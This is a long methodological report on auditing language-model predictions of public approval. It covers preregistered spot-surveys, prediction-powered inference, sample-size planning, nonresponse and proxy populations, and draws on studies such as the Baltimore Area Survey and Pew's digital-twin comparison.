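An auditor who surveys 100 of 1,000 volunteers leaves 900 predictions unchecked. If the auditor picks the 100 at random, every volunteer has the same chance of selection, whether the model is right or wrong about them. The error rate in the sample therefore differs from the rate among all 1,000 only by chance, and the auditor can calculate the likely size of that difference. If the model is wrong about 300 of the 1,000, for example, about 95% of possible samples of 100 contain between 21 and 39 wrong predictions. The auditor doesn't need to know how the model works or why it errs to do this calculation. Withheld votes are not a random sample, because people decided for themselves whether to cast them.

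The survey's result applies only to people who could have been drawn. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 volunteers left no address, and a sample of the other 700 shows that 62% of those 700 approve. Without an assumption about the missing 300, approval among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 43% to 73%, even before sampling error. For the same reason, a survey of volunteers can't check the operator's claim about the whole country. That requires a random sample of residents, for instance from a register of addresses. A commercial panel whose members chose to join wouldn't be enough, because they are volunteers too.

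### The order of work

The answers are good evidence only if the parties do things in the right order.

1. The operator freezes the model, including its version and settings, the prompt, and the code that turns its replies into numbers.
2. The operator predicts every volunteer's answer and deposits the predictions and the model's raw replies with the auditor or a registry that records the date.
3. The auditor draws the sample in a way that the operator can neither foresee nor influence.
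4. The auditor surveys the people in the sample, using the wording and response options that define the target answer, and doesn't tell them what the model predicted.
5. The auditor compares answers and predictions by a rule that both parties wrote down at the start.

An operator who knew in advance which people would be surveyed could improve only the predictions about them, perhaps by asking them first. To prevent this, the auditor can number the deposited predictions and pick among them with a program whose starting value comes from a public lottery held after the deposit, so that anyone can repeat the draw. The language model's raw replies matter because the company behind the model may change or withdraw it, after which nobody can reproduce the predictions. The operator should also register every spot-survey before it begins, because otherwise it could run five and publish only the most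 favourable.

Surveying people after the predictions are fixed removes two problems from the earlier tests. The model can't have memorised the answers, because they didn't exist when it made its predictions. If the operator chose the statement from 200 drafts for its high predicted score, the survey also measures the resulting overestimate, along with every other error, because the respondents' answers played no part in the choice.

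### Correcting the predicted approval rate

The auditor could simply report the approval rate in the sample and ignore the model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use the predictions as well. For an average, such as an approval rate, their estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i)-Y_i\right)$$

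The first term is the mean prediction for all *N* people. The second is the average amount by which the predictions *f*(*X<sub>i</sub>*) exceed the real answers *Y<sub>i</sub>* (1 for approval, 0 otherwise) among the *n* people in the sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already know this formula as the difference estimator. Their paper extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

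In the running example, the model predicts approval for 72% of the 1,000 volunteers. In a random sample of 100, it predicts approval for 70, but only 60 approve. The predictions are 10 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 72 − 10 = 62%. This is above the sample's own 60% because, judging by the predictions, the sample happened to be a little less favourable than the rest of the volunteers.

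The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where σ<sub>f−Y</sub> is the standard deviation of the differences between predictions and answers, and σ<sub>f</sub> is that of the predictions. Suppose the model wrongly predicted approval for 14 of the 100 people and missed 4 real approvals. The differences then have a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the first part of the formula gives a margin of 8 points. The second part is needed only if the people with predictions are themselves a sample from a larger population. It drops out for a claim about exactly these 1,000 volunteers, and would otherwise add half a point.

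The corrected estimate is therefore 62%, plus or minus 8 points, compared with 60%, plus or minus 10, from the human answers alone. Both margins shrink by a further 5% because the sample is a tenth of the whole group. The operator's prediction of 72% is outside the corrected interval of 54 to 70%, but its claim of majority support still holds because the whole interval is above 50%.

This interval gives a stronger guarantee than one based on calibration questions. Its 95% refers to repeated random draws of people for this particular statement, whereas the 95% from calibration questions is an average over many questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their result without assuming anything about the model's quality. They require the model to be independent of the sampled answers, and the sample and the rest to come from the same population, which the random draw ensures.

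### How much the predictions contribute

A bad model doesn't invalidate the corrected estimate, but it can make the estimate less precise than the human answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the predictions a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda f(\tilde X_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-\lambda f(X_i)\right)$$

With λ = 1 this is the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the human answers. The method uses the sample to estimate which weight gives the narrowest interval. The table applies the method to three models. Each model predicts approval for 72% of everyone and for 70 of the 100 people in the sample. In each case, 60 of those 100 people actually approve.

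| Correct predictions in the sample | Human answers alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 of 100 | 60% ± 9.6 | 62% ± 8.1 | 61.3% ± 7.5 (λ = 0.67) |
| 70 of 100 | 60% ± 9.6 | 62% ± 10.6 | 60.8% ± 9.0 (λ = 0.38) |
| 54 of 100 (no better than chance) | 60% ± 9.6 | 62% ± 13.1 | 60% ± 9.6 (λ = 0) |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for a new statement, since GPT-4o predicted about 70% of individual answers correctly on Kim and Lee's hidden questions. At that accuracy, the plain correction makes the estimate worse, and the tuned one improves it by only slightly more than half a point.

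Experiments with real surveys also found small gains. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used a US survey of what people ate in a day and two opinion questions from a Pew Research Center panel. The opinion questions were about people's standard of living compared with their parents', and whether Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of their decisions. Four small language models simulated the respondents, using several methods of prompting and training. Before correction, the estimated averages were off by 35 to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. The researchers then corrected them with 100 human answers.

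The plain correction reduced the average error to between 7% and 19%, but it was less precise than the 100 human answers alone, a loss equivalent to discarding about a third or more of those answers. The tuned correction reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%, and the predictions added as much precision as 1 to 14 extra respondents would have. The average weight on the predictions was about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so nearly all the information came from people.

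*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* reports similar results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tuned correction alone lowered the mean squared error by 3.6% on 68 questions about economic behaviour and by 1.5% on 133 political questions. The best weight was zero for 26 of the 68 economic questions.

With a much better model that got 95% of individual predictions right and whose errors balanced out, 100 answers would give a margin of error of 4.4 points, which would take about 480 answers without the model. But no model can be that accurate if many people's answers are unstable. For a single statement, then, a spot-survey mostly replaces the prediction, and the operator might as well publish the survey result.

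### Dividing scarce human answers

An operator that uses some human answers to train the model further can't use the same answers for the correction, because the model will fit them better than it fits anyone else's. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing them makes the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. The operator has to decide how many answers to use for training and how many to keep for the correction.

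Krsteski and colleagues tested this with 1,000 human answers from the diet survey. They used between 10 and 80% of the answers for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, and the rest for correction. Over 100 repetitions, the error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using a larger share for fine-tuning tended to increase precision, but the gains were uncertain and the error was higher. They recommend reserving 60 to 80% for correction. The experiment covered only one question, about calorie intake, so the best split for opinions may differ, but the result is evidence against the common practice of using every human answer for training.

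*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses every answer both to train models and to measure their errors, instead of reserving some answers for each purpose. With 1,000 answers in five groups of 200, the operator trains a model on four groups, measures its errors on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been used to measure errors. Each model's predictions are therefore corrected using only answers it wasn't trained on. In the paper's comparisons, this gave consistently more precise results than setting part of the data aside, and the width of the confidence intervals varied less. An auditor judging one frozen model should still keep the survey answers out of its training, since cross-prediction produces several models.

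If the auditor is checking several statements, they also have to decide how many people to ask about each. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* derives that, when the statements are equally important and answers cost the same, this number should be proportional to the standard deviation that remains after the best use of the predictions. If that standard deviation is 0.30 for one statement and 0.45 for another, an auditor collecting 1,000 answers should get 400 about the first and 600 about the second.

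Nobody knows these figures before the survey, so the researchers estimated them from the wording of earlier questions. The estimates correlated with the real values at 0.73 in the first survey and 0.48 in the political one. Together with the correction, this allocation reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% respectively, so most of the improvement came from asking more people where the model was least useful. A wrong estimate wastes some answers but doesn't invalidate the result.

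### How many people and how many statements

To estimate a single approval rate, you need (1.96 × standard deviation ÷ margin)² answers. The table compares using human answers alone, when approval is 60%, with using a plain correction whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Desired margin | Human answers alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 93 | 62 |
| ± 5 points | 369 | 246 |
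| ± 3 points | 1,025 | 683 |

The saving of a third depends on a model that is right about more than 80% of people. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such surveys, which become the usual formulas when the predictions are uninformative. It warns that planners who count predictions as real answers will recruit too few people. A cautious auditor therefore plans with the middle column and does not rely on any gain from the model.

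Some operators publish hundreds of predicted approval rates, too many to survey one by one. The auditor can then draw a random sample of statements and count *material errors*, for instance predictions that are more than 10 points from the real rate. If a share *p* of all published predictions contains a material error, the chance of finding none in 60 random checks is

$$(1-p)^{60}$$

If 5% of the predictions contain a material error, 60 random checks have a 4.6% chance of finding none. So if 60 checks find no material error, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the predictions contain one. A single error in the 60 raises that limit to 7.7%, and the auditor would need 93 checks in total, with no more than one error, to bring it back to 5%.

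A spot-survey puts an upper limit on the number of bad predictions but doesn't identify them. If the auditor checks 60 of 200 predicted rates and a government relies on one of the other 140, the auditor has no specific evidence about that rate. The auditor also has to sample from the predictions that the operator published, because a sample of all its drafts would understate the error among the highest-scoring ones.

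Each of the 60 checks relies on a survey that has its own sampling error. With 400 answers per statement, the margin is about 5 points, and the 60 checks require 24,000 answers, or 1,200 people who each respond to 20 statements. If these surveys catch only 80% of material errors, the limit rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. A stricter auditor could fail any statement with a measured gap above 5 points, which would catch nearly every error of 10 points or more. But even a perfect model would then fail about one check in 25 by chance, and would pass all 60 only 8% of the time. Larger surveys would allow the auditor to reduce both missed errors and false alarms.

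### Predictions registered before a survey in Baltimore

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) carried out most of this procedure in the Baltimore Area Survey, which questions a new representative sample of residents of Baltimore City and the surrounding county every year. They wanted to know whether simulated answers could help choose among draft questions.

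The researchers created one simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, then answered the questions planned for 2026. On 8 July 2026, before the new survey began, the researchers registered the predictions, the tests and the thresholds for success. The survey then collected answers from 1,161 residents. The main tests used 22 questions outside the planned overlap with 2025, on subjects such as local businesses, transport, housing and neighbours.

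Bafna and colleagues mainly tested whether the model put the questions in the right order. They ranked the questions by mean answer, variance (how much people's answers differed), and the gap between two groups. They compared the predicted and real rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

Even a perfect model wouldn't score 1, because the real ranking comes from a limited sample. To estimate how high a score could be, the researchers randomly split the real respondents into halves 1,000 times and correlated the rankings from the two halves.

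| Questions ranked by | Model and all respondents | Model and one half | One half and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

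The model predicted the city–county ranking of half the respondents almost as well as the other half did. The same was true for employment, but there the two halves agreed only moderately with each other, since the survey reached just 51 unemployed people. For mean answers, the halves agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98, while the model scored 0.71, so the gap is the model's own error. The model's score is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.90, because there were only 22 questions. Two simple alternatives scored much lower: copying the mean of the most similar 2025 question scored 0.22, and using the average for the subject area scored 0.19.

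Four of the six rankings passed the registered tests, but those for variance and ideology failed. The simulated respondents agreed with one another too much. For example, all of them said they never cycled, and their answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 among real people. The rankings for race and employment passed mainly because they captured the direction of the gaps. When the researchers ranked the questions by the size of the gap alone, the correlations fell to −0.05 and 0.07.

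An operator who publishes an approval rate needs the level to be right as well as the order, and here the results were mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median error of the predicted means was 0.06, and 14 of the 22 were within 0.10. The other eight included some very large misses:

| Question | Predicted mean | Real mean |
|---|---|---|
| How often people walk (higher means less often) | 0.30 | 0.67 |
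| Where people would prefer to live in three years | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Where people would go if they moved | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Whether windows were open in the past 24 hours (higher means fewer yes answers) | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| How hard it would be to find an equivalent home | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The model predicted that 85% of residents would walk a few times a week, compared with 16% in the survey. It predicted that 75% would prefer to stay in their current home, compared with 30%. In separate questions on neighbourhoods, it predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about an area called Homeland, but 56% said they knew nothing about it. An operator who simulates opinions on an unfamiliar rule should expect the same shortage of "don't know" answers. If errors above 0.10 count as material, eight failures in 22 would be too many to give any assurance that such errors are rare. The model also had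 far more information about each person than the operator in the running example, who has 20 votes per volunteer.

The study also shows why the deposit should include the raw replies. After registration, the researchers discovered that their code had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. They recalculated the predictions from the stored replies without using any 2026 data, and the table above reports the corrected figures. With the registered predictions, the correlation for means was 0.62 instead of 0.71. Employment scored 0.43 instead of 0.57 and failed its test, so three rankings passed instead of four. Bafna and colleagues publish both versions, which lets readers judge the correction. An auditor should also publish both but base the verdict on the registered version, since an operator's real predictions would have contained the error.

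An audit also needs a strict definition of a new question. Only nine of the 22 questions were new in both wording and answer scale, three had a new scale, and the other ten had appeared in the 2024 survey. Leaving out those ten raised the correlation for means to 0.80, so the repeats don't explain the model's success. Another six questions, about transport, were identical to questions from 2025. Every simulated respondent with a valid answer from that year repeated it, so including these questions would have raised the main result from 0.71 to 0.86 without the model predicting anything. The researchers had planned to keep them out of the main test, and an operator's auditor should likewise exclude any statement on which the model has already seen the person's vote.

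### A validation survey that tested something else

A survey of new people after the model has finished can look like a spot-survey without testing any predictions. Fish and colleagues ran one after GPT-4o had condensed the views in their abortion survey into five statements. They recruited 100 new people online through Prolific, selected to match the population by gender and 2020 vote, and asked them to rate those five statements and five others that GPT-4o had written in a single step from the same material.

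Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each of the five statements. Of the 100 participants, 84 had said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one had rated it below "well". For the rival list, the figures were 78 and three. They also looked for groups whose members would all prefer a statement from the rival list to their own. The largest had five members, fewer than the 20 needed for a justified complaint under their definition of fair representation.

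These are real answers from people who had no part in writing the statements, and they are good evidence that the list covers the main positions on abortion. But the researchers assigned people to statements after seeing their ratings, in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. The 84% therefore means that a well-fitting statement existed for most people, given groups of 20, but it doesn't mean that the model could have predicted which statement would suit whom. On the scale from 0 to 6, the average rating was 5.31 for the assigned statements but only 2.74 over all ten.

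The survey also did not test the individual predictions that the process relied on, which were about the first 100 people. Those people never saw the five final statements. Testing the predictions would have required asking them to rate the statements and comparing their ratings with the stored predictions. The process's list scored only slightly higher than the rival list, 84 to 78, and GPT-4o produced the rival list from a single instruction, without these predictions. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the predictions improved the result.

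For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a principle they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the generated list and on one another's statements, and the organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a group with a justified complaint. Unlike the validation survey, the vote would collect answers from the people whose opinions the model had predicted.

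### People who do not reply

Random selection is less useful when some of the selected people don't answer. If 60 of the 100 volunteers reply and 36 of them approve, approval among all 100 could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. Replacing the other 40 with more willing volunteers wouldn't narrow that range, but persuading 20 of the 40 to answer, with reminders or payment, would halve it.

The predictions help a little here, because the auditor has them for everyone. The correction is right if the model's average error is the same for people who reply and people who don't. Approval rates may differ between the two groups, as long as the model captures that difference. If the average errors differ, the corrected estimate is off by that difference multiplied by the share of people who didn't reply. Suppose the model overestimates approval by 10 points among those who reply and by 20 among the rest.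 With 40% missing, the overall overestimate is 14 points, so actual approval is 58%, while the corrected estimate is 62%. The auditor couldn't detect this 4-point error from the 60 replies alone.

The Baltimore researchers expected about 1,500 respondents and got 1,161. They weighted the sample to match the population, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons for not replying.

### Answers that come too late

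In Baltimore, most answers were too stable for an operator to blame failed predictions in general on people changing their minds between the prediction and the survey. Across 44 questions asked in both 2025 and 2026, the rankings of mean answers in the two years correlated at 0.98.

Answers to individual questions can still change. Worry about affording food fell from 0.35 to 0.23 on the 0 to 1 scale. The question about open windows had also appeared in 2025, and every simulated respondent repeated its earlier answer, so the large prediction error came from a real change in answers between the years. Opinions on AI could shift just as fast after a widely reported accident.

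The auditor can limit the problem by surveying people within days of the deposit, and can measure it by adding some existing statements to the questionnaire. If the volunteers who voted on those statements in March now approve of them at the same rate, a 10-point error on the new statement is unlikely to come from a general change of mood. The comparison should use approval rates, which are more stable than individual votes.

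### Small groups

A sample large enough for a country can be far too small for the groups within it. In a random sample of 1,000 residents, a group that makes up 2% of the population has about 20 members, and its approval rate has a margin of about 21 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires 369 answers from that group, which would mean surveying more than 18,000 people in an ordinary random sample. Sampling the group at a higher rate and reducing its weight in the national total costs less, but the auditor needs a list that shows who belongs to the group.

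Correcting the overall estimate doesn't necessarily correct the estimates for each group. Suppose the model overestimates approval by 5 points among 800 volunteers and by 30 points among the other 200. The average error is 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from both groups' estimates makes the overall estimate right, but leaves the majority's 5 points too low and the minority's 20 points too high. Krsteski and colleagues found a milder case in the diet survey. An overall correction reduced the error in six of the seven groups they examined, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

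To prevent this, the auditor has to calculate each group's correction from that group's own answers. An auditor with 1,000 answers can estimate one national rate to within 3 points, or ten group rates to within about 10 points each. With ten groups, there is also a 40% chance that at least one true rate falls outside its 95% interval, so a single group may fail by chance. The auditor can widen the intervals to allow for this, or survey the failing group again.

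## Proxy populations: testing on people who can be reached

An auditor can calculate a correction for a group only if members of that group answer the survey, and some people never do. Suppose 20% of the adults in the operator's country refuse every survey, have no address that an interviewer can find, or are almost never online. The operator's national figure of 72% includes them, but no spot-survey can check the predictions about them. The auditor can instead measure the model's error on a *proxy population*, people who answer surveys and stand in for those who don't.

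### The part of the error that nobody has measured

Write *p̂* for a group's predicted approval rate, *p* for its true one, and *e* = *p̂* − *p* for the model's error. With *T* for the target group and *P* for the proxy,

$$e_T = e_P + (e_T - e_P)$$

This is true of any two groups. The auditor measures *e<sub>P</sub>* with a survey and wants to use it in place of *e<sub>T</sub>*, which works only if the difference in brackets is close to zero. Writing out that difference gives

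$$e_T - e_P = (\hat p_T - \hat p_P) - (p_T - p_P)$$

The operator can supply the first bracket because it has predictions for both groups. The second bracket is the real difference in opinion between the groups, which nobody knows because the target group has never answered.

Suppose the model predicts 72% approval among both the 80% of the country that a survey can reach and the 20% that it can't. The survey finds that 62% of the reachable people approve, so the model overestimates their approval by 10 points. Applying the same correction to the unreachable people lowers their predicted approval to 62% as well. If only 40% of them would approve, the model's original error for that group is 32 points, and the correction removes only 10 of those points.

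The auditor needs evidence that the model correctly predicts how groups differ, because only then does its error on the proxy carry over to the target. This is separate from the model's average accuracy. A model whose estimates are 10 points too high for every group has the same error on both, but a model that is exactly right about the proxy will be wrong about the target if it misjudges how the target differs.

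How much this matters depends on the claim. In the example, true national approval is 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 40 = 57.6%, which is still a majority and would remain one unless approval among the unreachable fell below 2%. But an operator who publishes a figure for the unreachable group itself has no such margin for error, because without an assumption the true figure could be anything from 0 to 100%.

### What the two groups must have in common

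Medical statisticians face the same problem, which they call *transportability*, when they take a diagnostic model from one hospital system to another where nobody has recorded the patients' outcomes. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) describes the usual setup, in which researchers know people's traits in both populations but their outcomes in only one. It warns that a model's error in the first population may not reflect its error in the second when the data distributions differ.

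One reason is that the groups may contain different proportions of people for whom the model does badly. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) uses the term *prediction error modifiers* for traits that affect a model's performance. Suppose the model overrates approval by 5 points among people who are online every day and by 20 points among people who rarely are. If 90% of the proxy group but only 40% of the target group are online every day, the model's overall error is 6.5 points for the proxy group and 14 points for the target group. An auditor who knows these shares can reweight the proxy group's errors to calculate the 14-point error without any answers from the target group.

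Reweighting requires that, among people with the same recorded traits, the answer does not depend on which population they belong to. The paper calls this condition untestable. In the survey, people who are rarely online must be equally likely to approve whether they answer the survey or refuse. The proxy must also contain people of every kind found in the target. If it contains nobody who is rarely online, there are no errors from such people to reweight.

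The auditor can't prove the condition but can calculate what follows if it fails by a given amount. The paper does this with an *exponential tilt*. For a yes-or-no answer in its simplest form, the tilt multiplies the odds of approval in the target group by a chosen factor:

$$\frac{p_T(x)}{1-p_T(x)} = e^{\eta}\,\frac{p_P(x)}{1-p_P(x)}$$

Here *x* stands for a person's traits, and η = 0 means that people with the same traits approve equally often in both groups. If everyone has the same traits and 62% of the proxy approve, a factor *e*<sup>η</sup> of 2/3 gives 52% in the target, and a factor of 1/2 gives 45%. The target no longer has majority support once the factor is below about 0.61. No data can reveal the right factor, but the operator has to defend the specific claim that willingness to answer surveys changes the odds of approval by less than that.

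An auditor with several proxy groups can compare the model's error across them. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) combines several source studies to estimate a model's performance in a target population that has no outcome data. If the error differs between source groups even among people with the same recorded traits, those traits leave out something important, and the auditor has little reason to expect the error measured in the source groups to hold in the target population.

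### Choosing the stand-ins

An auditor can hide all the answers from one reachable group, estimate the model's error for that group from the other groups, and then check the estimate against the hidden answers. Repeating this for each region, age group and recruitment channel shows how far off such estimates tend to be. In the consultation, the auditor might hide the answers of everyone who joined through a community organisation and estimate the model's error for them from people who joined through social media. If the estimates are off by 3 points for most groups but by 20 for one, the auditor should find out what is unusual about that group. Every group in this test is reachable, so accurate estimates for ten of them are weaker evidence about people who refuse surveys than about an eleventh group that answers them.

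Late respondents come closer to the people who are missing. Some would have counted as non-respondents if the survey had closed a week earlier, so they may resemble the people who are still silent. Suppose the auditor invites 1,000 residents, and the model predicts 72% approval in every batch of replies:

| When they answered | People | Real approval | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first invitation | 500 | 66% | 6 points |
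| After two reminders | 100 | 60% | 12 points |
| After an offer of payment | 50 | 55% | 17 points |
| Never | 350 | unknown | unknown |

If the 350 people who didn't answer had the same average error as those who did, their error would be about 8 points. The trend suggests at least 17, but this estimate is uncertain because the last batch contains only 50 people and its approval rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The auditor can test the method on the existing batches by treating the survey as if it had closed after the first reminder and checking whether the trend predicts the later answers.

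Reluctant respondents can be poor proxies for people who never answer, because people stay silent for different reasons. Reminders reach people who were busy or away, and payment persuades the indifferent, but neither does much to persuade people who refuse because they distrust the organisation asking. If distrust also makes people oppose the organisation's proposals, even the most reluctant respondents will be too favourable to represent those who never answer.

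Official records sometimes cover everyone invited, so researchers can check whether late respondents resemble the people who never answered. These checks have given mixed results. Extra effort sometimes brings in people like those still missing, and sometimes only more people like those who had already answered. Even if the two groups match on a recorded fact, such as whether they voted, they may hold different opinions about AI assistants. An error that grows from batch to batch is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of error for people who never answered, but a steady error is only weak evidence for lowering it.

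A neighbouring region or country can stand in for one where nobody can run a survey. To test this substitution, the auditor can take pairs of neighbouring regions that can both be surveyed and measure how much the model's error differs within each pair. However, regions usually lack surveys because of conditions such as war, remoteness or a hostile government, which may also affect opinion.

An auditor can check regional estimates against local polls where these exist. Multilevel regression with poststratification, the pollsters' method described at the start of this report, estimates opinion in a small town by pooling information from similar people elsewhere. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a draft paper by the political scientists Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), notes that the method often relies on assumptions that may not hold. The comparison must allow for sampling error in the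 polls. Suppose the estimates and the polls differ by 7 points across 20 towns, measured as the square root of the average squared gap. If each poll has 400 respondents, sampling accounts for about 2.5 points, and the typical error of the estimates is √(7² − 2.5²), or about 6.5 points. With 100 respondents per poll, the same 7-point gap would imply an error of about 5 points. Newspapers and parties mostly pay for polls in large or politically contested places, so applying the result to villages again means transferring it from one population to another.

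### Digital twins of an American survey panel

In September 2026, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a detailed comparison of a model's error across groups. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) created a *digital twin* for each real respondent, a language model that answers as that person. The respondents belong to a nationally representative panel of randomly selected adults.

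The researchers repeated three surveys from January, March and April 2026 with 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 twins. Each twin's profile contained the person's demographics, past votes, ideology and 71 other variables from a 2025 survey on political attitudes. GPT-5.1, playing a social scientist, added a short commentary on what the profile implied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, then answered the questions one at a time. It was given its own earlier answers and the same survey version, language and question order as the real person.

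This was a generous test, since the operator in the running example knows far less about each person. All the people behind the twins had also answered the real survey, so the results describe the model's error on people who respond. Yet the twins' results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. Pew Research Center also calculated the average error for each group:

| Group | January | March | April | Average |
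|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 11.3 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| White adults | 11.7 | 14.1 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| Hispanic adults | 12.7 | 16.8 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Black adults | 14.1 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 15.1 |
| Democrats and leaners | 12.2 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Republicans and leaners | 15.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| College graduates | 11.1 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| High school or less | 12.3 | 16.1 | 12.5 | 13.6 |

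Suppose an auditor had tested the model only on White adults and certified their average error, 12.5 points, as the error for everyone. The actual average was 15.1 points for Black adults, so the auditor would have understated their error by about a sixth. The average for Republicans was higher still, at 16.1 points. Such a difference can change a conclusion. If the model predicts 65% approval among Republicans, an overestimate of 12.5 points would still leave a majority in favour, but an overestimate of 16.1 points would not.

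Sampling noise explains little of these gaps. Smaller groups have noisier results, which raises their measured error, but in a simple random sample of 400 people, noise would raise an average error of 12.5 points only to about 12.7.

The auditor also could not fix the certificate by measuring the gap between two groups once and adding it from then on. The model's error was 2.9 points higher for Republicans than for Democrats in January, about equal in March, and 4.5 points higher in April. The gap between Black and White adults went from 2.4 points to 4.4 and then to 1.1. The surveys covered different topics, so the unmeasured difference depends on the questions as well as on the people.

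Pew Research Center also reports that the twins did especially badly for people who rarely or never use the internet. An online consultation attracts few such people, so its volunteers are a poor proxy for them. Late respondents don't solve this problem if they also answer online.

### When the correction itself is carried over

Average errors hide larger errors on individual questions. The next table uses results from the same study, including some from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026). Each row uses the error for one group, the proxy, to correct the prediction for the other group.

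| Question | Proxy and its error | Target | Predicted | Corrected | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of US strikes against Iran | Democrats, 0 | Republicans | 93% | 93% | 67% |
| Conflict will leave Iranians worse off | Republicans, −4 | Democrats | 94% | 98% | 56% |
| Likely to follow the World Cup | Non-Hispanic adults, −3 | Hispanic adults | 97% | 100% | 42% |
| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | Democrats, −10 | Republicans | 35% | 45% | 67% |
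| Acceptable to film immigration officers | Democrats, +11 | Republicans | 72% | 61% | 60% |

The correction works almost perfectly on filming, because the model overrated acceptance by nearly the same amount in both parties. On face coverings, it removes a third of the error. On the strikes, a test on Democrats would have found no error. On the World Cup, the correction makes a very bad estimate slightly worse. The researchers picked most of these questions to illustrate failures, so the table doesn't show how often a correction fails. It does show that a model can have almost no error for one group and be off by 26 or even 55 points for another.

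In both rows on Iran, the model turned a majority view within a party into a nearly unanimous one, as it did on a number of other political questions. Pew Research Center found that on 47% of the questions, at least one answer option got no responses from the twins, which never happened with the real respondents. For example, 98% of twins thought that China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42% of the real respondents. A model that exaggerates whatever is typical of a group will do worst where opinion in the group is divided, and the auditor can't tell whether an unreachable group is divided.

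The twins also chose "not sure" too rarely. On opinion questions that offered the option, people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%, according to Pew Research Center, even though the model had been told that respondents may not know about some topics. This makes it harder to use the error measured in a proxy group to estimate the error in a target group when one has more undecided people than the other. Suppose 10% of the proxy and 30% of the target are unsure about the medical-sources statement, and the rest of each group splits 72 to 28 in favor. A model that predicts the split correctly but puts 4% of each group as unsure will predict 69% approval in both. Its error is about 4 points in the proxy and 19 in the target.

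An error measured for one model can't be assumed to hold for another either. The researchers ran the January survey with both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.6, using the same 6,700 profiles. Pew Research Center reports fairly close average errors of 13.3 and 11.4 points, but the models were accurate on almost entirely different questions. Among real Republicans, 38% thought that Republicans in Congress have an obligation to support President Trump's policies. Opus predicted 19% and GPT predicted 73%. Both models already have successors, which may be more accurate.

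### Party stereotypes and rare combinations

Shor, Kennedy and Austin studied what a model relies on when it plays a survey respondent. They used 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, answered by more than 17,000 Americans, and tested models ranging from small ones run on a desktop computer to commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini. The models relied heavily on each person's party and used other traits much less accurately.

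For every model, the median error in estimated support was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-5 mini's median error was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and Grok 4.1 Fast's was 30 and 12. This matches Pew's overall result, although Pew's March survey shows that the pattern can disappear on some topics.

Accuracy for the whole country can hide these errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, missed national support by 10 points on average. Its average errors were 18 points for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans, or about 21 points when weighted by group size. About half the error disappeared from the national figure because errors for different parties cancelled out. They may not cancel out in a region with a different mix of parties, so an auditor who applies the national figure there may underestimate the error.

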